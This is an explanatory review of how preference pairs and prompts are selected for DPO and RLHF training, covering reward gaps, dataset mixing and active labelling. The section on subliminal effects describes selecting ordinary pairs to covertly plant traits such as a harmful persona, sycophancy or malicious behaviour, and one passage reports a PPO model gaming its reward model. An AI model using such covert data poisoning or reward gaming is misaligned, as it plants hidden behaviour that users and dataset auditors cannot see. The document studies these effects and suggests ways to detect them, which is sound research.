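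To test this, the team gathered five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on different combinations of them. The table gives the model's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. OpenAssistant 2 is a later release of the volunteer-built dataset.

| Chosen / rejected response | OpenAssistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
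|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. On OpenAssistant 2, the corresponding gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

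When the rejected response stays the same, though, a better chosen response also widens the gap. The team therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback that varied the gap and the quality of the chosen response separately:

| Average score of chosen response | Average reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
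| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Throughout the table, the win rate falls as the chosen response's score falls, whatever the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. Each extra point in the chosen response's score raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points when the gaps were similar, while each extra point of gap raised it by only 0.3 to 0.9 points when the chosen responses were identical.

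Pan and colleagues also show that DPO can come close to ordinary imitation when the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being tuned keeps writing new rejected ones. For each pair, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to σ(−implicit gap), where the implicit gap is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. If β is small, the implicit gap stays near 0 and σ stays near one half for every pair. Lowering the log-probability of responses as often as the model writes them then has no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1. This leaves roughly SFT on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

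In their test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses. On OpenAssistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Song and colleagues similarly found that better responses improved their SFT models almost as much as their preference-tuned models.

This explains why DPO benefits from pairs with large gaps, but not why Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs were better for reward models too. A reward model only scores responses and never learns to write like the chosen ones.

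### Two kinds of gap

Studies that favour small gaps often use the implicit gap, which measures how strongly a language model's tuning has already separated the two responses, rather than the gap between a reward model's scores. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that a pair can have a large gap by one measure and a small gap by the other. When the reward model's gap is large and the implicit gap is small, the language model hasn't yet learned a preference that is clear in the reward model's scores.

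In a perfectly tuned model, the two gaps would be equal. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate how much a model still has to learn from a pair:

alignment potential = |reward model's gap| − |implicit gap|

The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabelled pair would look extremely valuable. With them, the difference is only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the measure also gives low ratings to pairs that the language model confidently gets wrong, which is a drawback. Training on the top-rated 40% of pairs worked better with this measure than with either gap alone, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

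Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, selected pairs by the implicit gap alone. They calculated it with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained other models on them. They argue that these pairs produce the largest updates because DPO weights each pair by σ(−implicit gap), which is 0.5 for a tie and only 0.05 for a gap of 3. But the model being trained starts with an implicit gap of 0 for every pair, so all pairs start with the same weight, whatever their gap in the model used to select them.

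With DPO, training on the selected tenth of the pairs beat training on a random tenth by about a point on each of four datasets, and it beat training on the full dataset on seven of eight reported win rates. But reward models trained on the full dataset had higher overall accuracy than those trained on the selected tenth on three of the four datasets, and higher reasoning accuracy on all four. On one dataset, reasoning accuracy was 61% with the selected tenth and 84% with all the pairs.

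The selected pairs may not have been near-ties. Qi and colleagues ranked the gaps by their signed value, so the pairs that the selecting model got most wrong came first. If that model ordered less than 90% of a dataset correctly, the selected tenth contained only pairs that it got wrong.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend removing pairs of this kind. They trained DPO models on one half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. This loss is −log σ(implicit gap), so it ranks pairs by the same formula as Qi and colleagues' method, but Gao and colleagues discard the hardest pairs, which Qi and colleagues keep. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback than on all of it, and they also did better with the easiest 60% of a smaller dataset than with the full set.

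Mislabelled pairs could explain this, so the team reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance did not recover, so they concluded that label errors are not the main cause. But reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If a third were wrong, reversing them would leave two-thirds wrong.

Gao and colleagues propose instead that the hardest pairs are beyond the model's capacity. With the Qwen 2.5 models, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Wibisono and colleagues found a larger benefit from easy pairs in small models, which fits this explanation. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also concludes that a pair's value depends on the model, and that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

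It is still unclear why the hardest tenth worked so well for Qi and colleagues. Both their team and Gao and colleagues used UltraFeedback and tuned models of similar size. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues selected pairs using models trained on that dataset, so a high loss marked pairs that conflicted with the rest of it. Qi and colleagues used a model tuned on other data, which may have picked out pairs that were merely unfamiliar.

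### Selecting prompts

A developer can also select whole prompts according to the responses they produce. One way is to rank them by preference variance, the measure from *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. The team sampled five responses to each prompt and used a reward model's scores to estimate the chance that each would beat each of the others:

preference variance = average of ( σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) − 0.5 )² over all pairs of responses

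The variance is 0 if all the responses are equally good and approaches 0.25 if every pair has a near-certain winner. The team proved that the size of a prompt's DPO update can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the variance in the model's own preferences, but a prompt with high variance may still produce a small update.

The team then trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

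| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The top half always did best, although in one case it beat the random half by only 0.2 points. Each training pair consisted of a prompt's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so prompts in the top half also tended to have larger score gaps between the two responses. The result therefore supports training on clear comparisons.

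Across two other datasets and three reward models, selecting prompts by variance also led to win rates 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than selecting them by the largest gap between any two responses. One reason may be that a single terrible response can create a large gap. If four responses score 0 and the fifth scores −10, the largest gap is 10, but six of the ten pairs are ties and the variance is only 0.10. Scores of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 have a largest gap of 8 but a variance of 0.20.

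In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at the average score of ten responses sampled from the model, instead of the spread, and called a prompt difficult if that average was low. DPO on the most difficult quarter of UltraFeedback produced lower win rates than DPO on the same number of easier prompts (24.2% compared with 29.5% for a Tülu 3 model, and 26.0% compared with 28.6% for a Mistral model). Dropping the most difficult quarter from the full dataset improved both models slightly. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difficult and easier prompts worked about equally well, with win rates of 34.3% and 34.8%.

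Training on difficult prompts might work badly because even the best responses sampled for them are poor, which would fit Pan and colleagues' findings. Xiao's team tried to fix this by picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five, and by taking it from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Neither change beat training on the standard full dataset, nor did training on easy prompts first. Poor chosen responses therefore don't seem to be the whole problem.

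A low average reward may reflect a prompt's subject more than its difficulty, because reward scores aren't always comparable between prompts. However, the team found that two reward models trained on different data ranked prompts similarly.

### Why the worst response can be a poor choice

Developers who sample several responses to a prompt often train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this works less well as the number of samples grows. They treated the scores for each prompt as a bell curve and picked seven points on it: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then tested all 21 pairings on four models. The best rejected response was about two standard deviations below the mean, not the minimum. Pairs with small gaps in score did poorly.

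In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the worst of five responses may have worked best as the rejected response because the minimum of so few samples isn't extreme. The lowest of five scores is typically about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.5 for the lowest of 100.

Pan and colleagues' formula suggests why an extremely bad response may be less useful. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes good, middling and bad responses equally often. Of the chosen responses, 80% are good, 18% middling and 2% bad. If 20% of the rejected responses are good, 40% middling and 40% bad, the ideal tuned model writes a good response 89% of the time. If the rejected responses are instead 20% good, 20% middling and 60% bad, this falls to 81%, because the data contain less evidence against middling responses, the tuned model's most common failure. With β at 0.1, the ideal model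 would write almost only good responses in both cases, so this is at best part of the explanation.

### When near-ties are worth labelling

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, provide a mathematical case for near-ties. In their setting, a reward model has to identify the better response in every pair of a fixed collection, using as few labels as possible. It can request a label for any pair, including the same pair more than once. For each pair, it keeps an estimate of the reward gap with a margin of error. If the whole range lies on one side of 0, the winner is already clear. A simple version of their method always labels the pair with the highest priority:

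priority = margin of error − |estimated gap|

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of 1.5 has a priority of −1.5 and needs no more labels. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5 has a priority of 0.3. The second pair comes first, even though its gap is known more precisely, because either response could still be the better one.

This can save many labels. If labeling one of d pairs gives no information about the others, and every pair has a reward gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε, a standard method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's method needs about d + 1/ε². Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, respectively.

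The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators' errors follow a known formula, such as Bradley-Terry. The method can handle random errors because repeated labels average them out. But if two responses differ in reward by only 0.1, it takes more than 1,000 labels to be 95% sure which is better, and choosing the wrong one would hardly matter to a user. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as an equal failure, however small the difference. They also don't establish how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model tuned with it.

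Developers often collect only one label per pair. In a very simple case, it is possible to calculate how much that label contributes. Suppose a reward model has a single unknown weight, with a true value of 1, and multiplies it by the difference between the responses in one feature. The reward gap then equals that difference, and the information a label provides about the weight is:

information = gap² × σ(gap) × ( 1 − σ(gap) )

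This is 0.002 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.20 at a gap of 1. It peaks at 0.44 when the gap is about 2.4 and 92% of labels are right, then falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5. A near-tie is almost useless here because the two responses hardly differ. With several features, a near-tie can also come from large differences that cancel out, for example when one response is much more thorough and the other is much easier to read. Such a pair is very informative about how the weights compare, even though its label is nearly random.

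Near-ties are most useful when errors are random, when a developer can collect several labels per pair, and when the responses differ in ways that matter. Clear comparisons are better when errors are systematic, because repeated labelling doesn't remove those errors. For example, if a reward model scores longer responses 0.5 too high, it will mislabel every pair in which the shorter response is better by less than 0.5, however many times it scores the pair. It will still correctly label a pair in which the shorter response is better by 3.

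## Mixing and trimming existing datasets

Developers who can't afford to collect their own preference pairs usually download several public datasets, combine them and drop the pairs that look bad. An early experiment suggested that combining datasets helps a great deal. In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) used DPO to tune a Mistral-7B model on three datasets, separately and together. One had 6,000 training pairs with conversational prompts, another had 10,000 with question-and-answer prompts, and the third, UltraFeedback, had 51,000.

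They trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data, three times each with different random samples. A judge then compared each tuned model with the original on MT-Bench, a small set of test questions. At its best, the model trained on the combined data won 19.1 percentage points more often than it lost. The best result from any single dataset was 8.5 points. The combined set was only a third larger than UltraFeedback alone, so the variety of the data probably mattered more than the amount.

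More data generally helped, but unevenly. The average gain dipped at 60% of the combined data and then recovered, and one of the three runs followed a different pattern from the other two. Bernardelle and Demartini also concluded that conversational prompts work better than question-and-answer prompts, but their results barely support this. The conversational dataset nearly matched UltraFeedback's peak (7.5 points against 8.3) with about an eighth as many pairs. However, its average over all data sizes was lower (4.9 points against 7.6), and the datasets differed in much more than prompt format.

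### Five public datasets compared

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on five datasets, using the same SFT data and settings each time, and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the preferences | Information-seeking | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
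| TuluDPO | 273,000 | Mix of many sources, including UltraFeedback | 38% | 17% | 12% |
| ORPO | 44,000 | Mix of public datasets, with a minimum score for chosen responses | 38% | 29% | 9% |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 | GPT-4's ratings of responses from 17 models | 49% | 4% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | Human ratings | 51% | 3% | 5% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 | Working code against a version with bugs added | 0% | 0% | 100% |

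The task shares come from labels that the team added to every pair. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned each prompt one of 12 task types, a difficulty level, and a quality rating from "very poor" to "excellent" for how clear and specific it was. The reward model FsfairX then scored both responses. If the rejected response got the higher score, the team counted the pair as misordered.

By this test, 20% to 30% of the pairs in each dataset were misordered, except in Code-Preference-Pairs, where the share was lower. These pairs were not necessarily all mislabelled, because many pairs are near-ties on which people also disagree, and FsfairX makes mistakes. FsfairX was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it isn't a fully independent check on that dataset or on TuluDPO. HelpSteer2 looked weakest on the other measures. Its reward gaps clustered around zero, and the judge rated 35% of its prompts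 average or worse, compared with less than 25% in the other datasets.

The table shows how many points each dataset added to the scores of the SFT models. All columns except the last are for Llama.

| Dataset | Following instructions (IFEval) | Competition maths (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) | Science questions (ARC-C) | All 14, Llama | All 14, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +7.9 | +10.6 | +9.3 | +3.0 | +3.9 | +3.0 |
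| ORPO | −0.8 | +8.3 | +6.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.9 | +6.7 | +3.7 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | +1.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | −2.6 | +3.0 | +12.8 | −9.9 | +0.1 | +1.6 |

Code-Preference-Pairs improved coding the most but caused Llama large losses on other tests, including 7 points on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Qwen had no such losses on ARC-C or HellaSwag, so how much a narrow dataset harms other skills depends on the model.

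The share of a dataset devoted to a task is a poor guide to the dataset's effect on that task. TuluDPO has about 46,000 maths prompts and UltraFeedback about 2,200, yet UltraFeedback's gain on MATH was almost two-thirds as large as TuluDPO's. Even the code pairs, which contain no maths, added 3 points.

Size complicates the ranking. Llama and Qwen each went through every dataset once, in batches of 128, which makes about 2,100 updates for TuluDPO and fewer than 90 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's poor showing may therefore mean only that training stopped almost as soon as it started. Size can't be everything, though. Djuhera and colleagues also tested six other models, and ORPO beat the larger UltraFeedback on seven of the eight in total. (This follows the paper's detailed results. Its summary table swaps the two datasets for the six additional models.)

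### Building UltraMix

The team then used its labels to build a better dataset from all five. It kept a pair only if the prompt was rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and if the chosen response outscored the rejected one. Next, it dropped the pairs whose chosen responses scored lowest, a quarter of those left in each general dataset and four-fifths of the code pairs. Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs.

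On average, this first version beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, and it was worse at code and at following instructions. In response, the team added about 17,000 pairs, mainly for maths and code, and then 3,000 high-scoring pairs for information-seeking and reasoning, this time accepting prompts of average quality. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them come from TuluDPO.

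The table compares it with TuluDPO, and with a version of TuluDPO from which the team removed only the misordered pairs.

| Benchmark | Llama: TuluDPO | Llama: misordered pairs removed | Llama: UltraMix | Qwen: TuluDPO | Qwen: misordered pairs removed | Qwen: UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.8 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 40.5 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
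| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.5 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 43.1 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.4 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| All 14 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

UltraMix did better than TuluDPO on every benchmark with Qwen and on all but one with Llama, where they tied. On the six other models, its average was 1.1 to 1.9 points higher. Training Llama on UltraMix took 8 hours instead of 11 on an eight-GPU machine. But labelling more than 400,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter model probably cost far more than one training run saves.

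Llama's biggest gain, on TruthfulQA, is somewhat suspect. UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from that benchmark, and they may also be in TuluDPO and UltraMix unless someone removed them. Training on code pairs also raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, so the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with learning facts.

Djuhera and colleagues changed the recipe after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, then tested the new version on the same benchmarks. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those benchmarks.

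### Cleaner labels or a better mix of tasks

Removing the misordered pairs from TuluDPO accounts for about half of UltraMix's advantage with Llama and a little over a third with Qwen. That share varies a lot by benchmark. With Qwen, the filter produced nearly all of the gain on competition maths but only about a seventh of the gain on school maths. The filter also helped on every other dataset, and the average rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten combinations of dataset and model.

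The first version of UltraMix also used this filter, together with filters for prompt quality and high scores, and included pairs from four other datasets. It did no better than TuluDPO with only the misordered pairs removed. It scored 54.2 against 54.9 with Llama, and both scored 60.5 with Qwen. The rest of UltraMix's advantage therefore appeared only when the team added pairs for particular tasks.

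The mix of tasks hardly changed between the first version and the last, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. Information-seeking prompts went from 31.4% to 32.7% of the data, reasoning from 5.6% to 7.4%, and maths from 18.6% to 19.0%. (These shares are from the paper's full breakdown, and a shorter table in it gives conflicting ones.) But many of the pairs did change. The dataset grew by 20,000 pairs, while the number from TuluDPO rose by about 38,000 and the number from UltraFeedback fell by about 17,000. The two datasets share many prompts, and the team kept only one pair for each, so the new pairs probably replaced existing ones.

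Two further ablations are inconclusive. Leaving out the preference-reward filter but keeping the quality and task filters lowered the averages to 52.9 and 58.8, below TuluDPO, which suggests that a consistent order matters more than anything else in the recipe. But using only the preference-reward filter lowered them further, to 51.7 and 57.8, and left Llama worse at school maths than before DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that removing misordered pairs helped in ten out of ten cases, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

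No ablation separates the effects of cleaner labels and a better mix of tasks. Separating them would require a dataset of the same size with UltraMix's task shares and the misordered pairs left in, and another with 20,000 extra pairs chosen at random. Even the benefit of removing misordered pairs may not come from cleaner labels, because a chosen response that scores below the rejected one is often a poor response, and DPO benefits a good deal from better chosen responses.

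The team also tried keeping only pairs with large reward gaps. On HelpSteer3, keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered the averages for two groups of benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.5 points, while removing misordered pairs raised them by 0.3 to 0.5. Filtering by gap size also discarded more of the data, so the result may not contradict the studies that favour clear comparisons.

### Five million prompts that didn't help

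Adding prompts does not always improve a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ByteDance team had a million prompts for PPO and collected five million more. A model trained on all six million scored 37.7 on the team's tests, the same as one trained on the original million.

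To find out why, the team looked at the rewards. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several SFT model responses for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but the researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference. The model had learned phrasings that the reward model scored too highly.

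The team therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, after adjusting for score differences between subjects, and added them to the original million. It also trained on code first, then added maths, and only later used the full range of tasks. Answers in code and maths can be checked with programs and known solutions, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

Together, the two changes raised scores on a harder set of tests by 1.2 points for a model with about 25 billion parameters and 1.4 for one with about 150 billion. Human judges gave the larger model's responses an average score of 67.6, up from 64.4. Selecting prompts accounted for 1.1 points of the larger model's 1.4-point gain on the tests. Keeping 10% of the new prompts worked better than keeping 20% or 50%. The team didn't report results for a random 10%, so it isn't certain that the low scores made these prompts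 useful.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite for DPO, where prompts with low average rewards were the least useful. The results may differ because PPO keeps optimizing against the reward model, so prompts with inflated scores do more harm in PPO than in DPO.

Shen and colleagues also found that responses became less varied as training went on. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model's next word is hard to predict. With the selected prompts and the new training order, entropy was higher than with ordinary PPO for creative writing and role play, but lower for maths, code and other reasoning.

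Their explanation is that for creative tasks the reward model distinguishes only between responses that differ greatly. Creative prompts with very different responses therefore get the highest scores, and the selection removes them before the language model can learn one crude way of raising its reward. Restoring the maths and logic prompts that the selection had removed improved results slightly, which suggests that the method helps mainly by removing unsuitable creative prompts.

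### Traits that no single pair shows

Selecting pairs can also teach a model something that none of them contains. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed this with a method called logit-linear selection. It starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction given to a model before a conversation, such as one to always answer in Spanish. A model then scores every pair in an ordinary preference dataset:

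score = [ log p(chosen | x, s) − log p(rejected | x, s) ] − [ log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x) ]

Here x is the user's prompt and s is the system prompt. The first bracket measures how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one when the model has the system prompt, and the second measures the same without it. If the brackets are 2.3 and 2.0, the score is 0.3, so the system prompt makes the model favour the chosen response slightly more. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains another model on them, without the system prompt.

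The explanation relies on the observation that a language model's log-probability for a response is roughly the product of two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the user's prompt and the response together. The instruction is therefore a direction in a space with about 10,000 dimensions, and the score measures how far a pair points in that direction. Almost any pair points slightly towards or away from the instruction, even if its text is unrelated. Training on thousands of pairs that all point the same way adds up their small effects.

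Suppose each of 25,000 pairs pushes the model by 0.01 towards Spanish and by 1 in a random direction. The push towards Spanish is a hundred times smaller than the random push in each pair, but across all the pairs it adds up to 250, while the random pushes largely cancel and add up to only about 158, the square root of 25,000.

*Lecture 20* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes on a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, describes how the experiments ruled out simpler explanations. The team removed pairs openly related to the target trait and used only English data for the language tests. The trained models still answered in the target language, mentioned a chosen animal more often, or took on a harmful persona. The selected pairs also affected models outside the family of the model that had scored them.

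Later work found the same effect with traits that matter more for safety. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a small model to pick 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in the Tulu 2.5 dataset, with system prompts for sycophancy or malicious behaviour. DPO on the selected pairs made the intended trait stronger than in either the original model or a model trained on randomly chosen pairs. The paper also presents a method that infers from the data a system prompt that might explain it, which could help people check datasets made by others.

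How strongly the trait comes through depends on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train on 15,000 selected pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A higher β made the hidden trait stronger, and at a low β it didn't appear at all. This is surprising because a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which should limit side effects. The researchers suggest that training under a tight constraint favors a simple change that fits many pairs at once, such as the hidden trait.

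In all of these experiments, someone chose the pairs to plant a trait. Nobody has shown that an ordinary quality filter plants one by accident, but a filter such as UltraMix's also selects tens of thousands of pairs by one model's scores. If that model has a slight bias, reading a sample of the selected pairs may not reveal it. A better check would be to train a second model on the same number of randomly selected pairs and compare the two models' answers to questions unrelated to the data.

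## Choosing which answers to have labelled

A developer can save on labels by sampling many responses to each prompt and paying for a label only on a well-chosen pair, as Jinnai and Honda did. Filtering a finished dataset doesn't save on labels, because someone has already paid for them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that also samples many responses and selects a pair to label. It matches ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels.

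### Labelling the least certain pair

The team started with a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, after SFT but before any RLHF. Their method, information-directed exploration, takes prompts in batches of 64 and repeats five steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 small extra networks estimates the outcome of every pair. Each network gives its own probability that an annotator would prefer one response to the other.
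3. The annotator labels one pair per prompt, the one for which the 100 probabilities vary most.
4. The reward model and the small networks train on the 64 new labels.
5. The language model trains on responses that the updated reward model has scored.

The 100 small networks share the main body of the reward model and add well under 5% to its parameters. Each has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns. Since they all learn from the same labels, their predictions come to agree on pairs like those already labelled, but the random parts keep their predictions different on other pairs.

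A pair's outcome can be uncertain because the answers are nearly tied or because the networks disagree. If all 100 networks give a probability of 50%, the variance is 0, and the label would be a coin flip. If half give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label helps to show which half is right. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

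### The nudge that prevents a collapse

The language model's update for a response A, compared with a response B, is:

update = ( P(A over B) − 0.5 + ε ) × gradient of log p(A | x) − drift penalty

The gradient is the change in the model's weights that makes A more likely. The drift penalty keeps the model close to a moving average of its recent weights. Each pair goes through the formula in both orders, so if the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning and ε is 0, the push is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B.

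The team calls the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. With an ε of 0.01, the pushes would be +0.21 and −0.19. Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while and then made it much worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse, but the resulting models were not as good.

It isn't clear why such a small change works, but it may offset the negative pushes, which can otherwise move probability onto text that the model would never normally write. The model here picks each token from only its five most likely candidates, so equal pushes on everything it writes shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If it could pick any token, these pushes should cancel out on average.

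### Tenfold measured, thousandfold projected

The annotator in these experiments was simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences scored both responses, the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, and a random draw with that probability determined the label. The same simulated annotator then compared the tuned models with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000.

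The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the tuned model matches the starting model, and b determines how quickly its remaining losses shrink. If b is 0.1, ten times as many labels reduce the losses by about a fifth.

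When two methods have different values of b, the gap between them widens as the number of labels grows. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and of 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500.

The thousandfold estimate also requires extending the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. This extrapolation depends on offline RLHF continuing to improve towards a 100% win rate, but Hou and colleagues found that its benefits level off. The tenfold gain is well supported within the simulation, but the thousandfold gain is little more than a guess.

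The simulation probably overstates how well the method would work with human raters. Its errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes, and it represents a single rater with fixed standards. Because the same simulation also scores the final models, the experiment measures how quickly a model can learn to produce answers that rater prefers. With people, the method would also need annotators who can respond at once, since the models change after every 64 labels.

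All 200,000 training prompts were different and came in random order, so the method chose only pairs, and the team leaves choosing prompts to future work. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues do choose prompts, before generating any responses. Their method, DOTA, groups similar prompts, tries a few from each group, and returns to groups where the model still gives the rejected response a high probability compared with the chosen one. It also occasionally revisits neglected groups. On three models, DOTA achieved comparable results with a third of the computation. A reward model supplied the labels, so the method reduced computing time but not annotators' work.

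### Fresh responses or better pairs

The tenfold gain could come from labelling the current model's responses, from choosing better pairs, or from both. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods that help to separate these:

| Method | Source of the labelled responses | Pair labelled | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Random | Once, after all labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Model from the previous round | Random | From scratch, every 25,600 labels |
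| Online RLHF | Current model | Random two of 16 responses | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current model | Least certain of 120 pairs | Every 64 labels |

The other three methods did much better than offline RLHF, and exploration did best. The tenfold figure compares the first row with the last, and the team gives no such figure for the steps in between.

Comparing offline with periodic RLHF is the fairest test of fresh responses, because the two train in the same way. Besides using fresh responses, online RLHF includes the nudge and trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, where offline RLHF uses a random pair. Online RLHF's lead therefore can't be due to freshness alone.

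The effect of choosing pairs is easier to isolate, because online RLHF and exploration differ in little else. The reward model for exploration has a slightly larger final section, but using a larger section did not help the other methods.

Both online methods generate 32 responses for every label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for another prompt used only to train the language model. They need fewer labels partly because they use more computation for each one.

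### Why fresh responses help

Part of the theoretical explanation is coverage, which measures how well the available data represent the responses a better model would write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it for data from the reference model as the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and responses:

p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

Suppose the ideal model would write a certain kind of answer 20% of the time, but the reference model does so only 0.1% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 200, and a lower ratio means better coverage. Here, 1,000 pairs of answers from the reference model will contain about two such answers.

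Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed dataset needs good coverage of the responses of every model that training could produce, while RLHF needs it only for models close to the reference. RLHF calculates its drift penalty on new responses from the model in training, so the penalty rises if the model starts to write something unusual. DPO uses only the responses in the dataset, so the model can shift probability to other responses without changing the loss.

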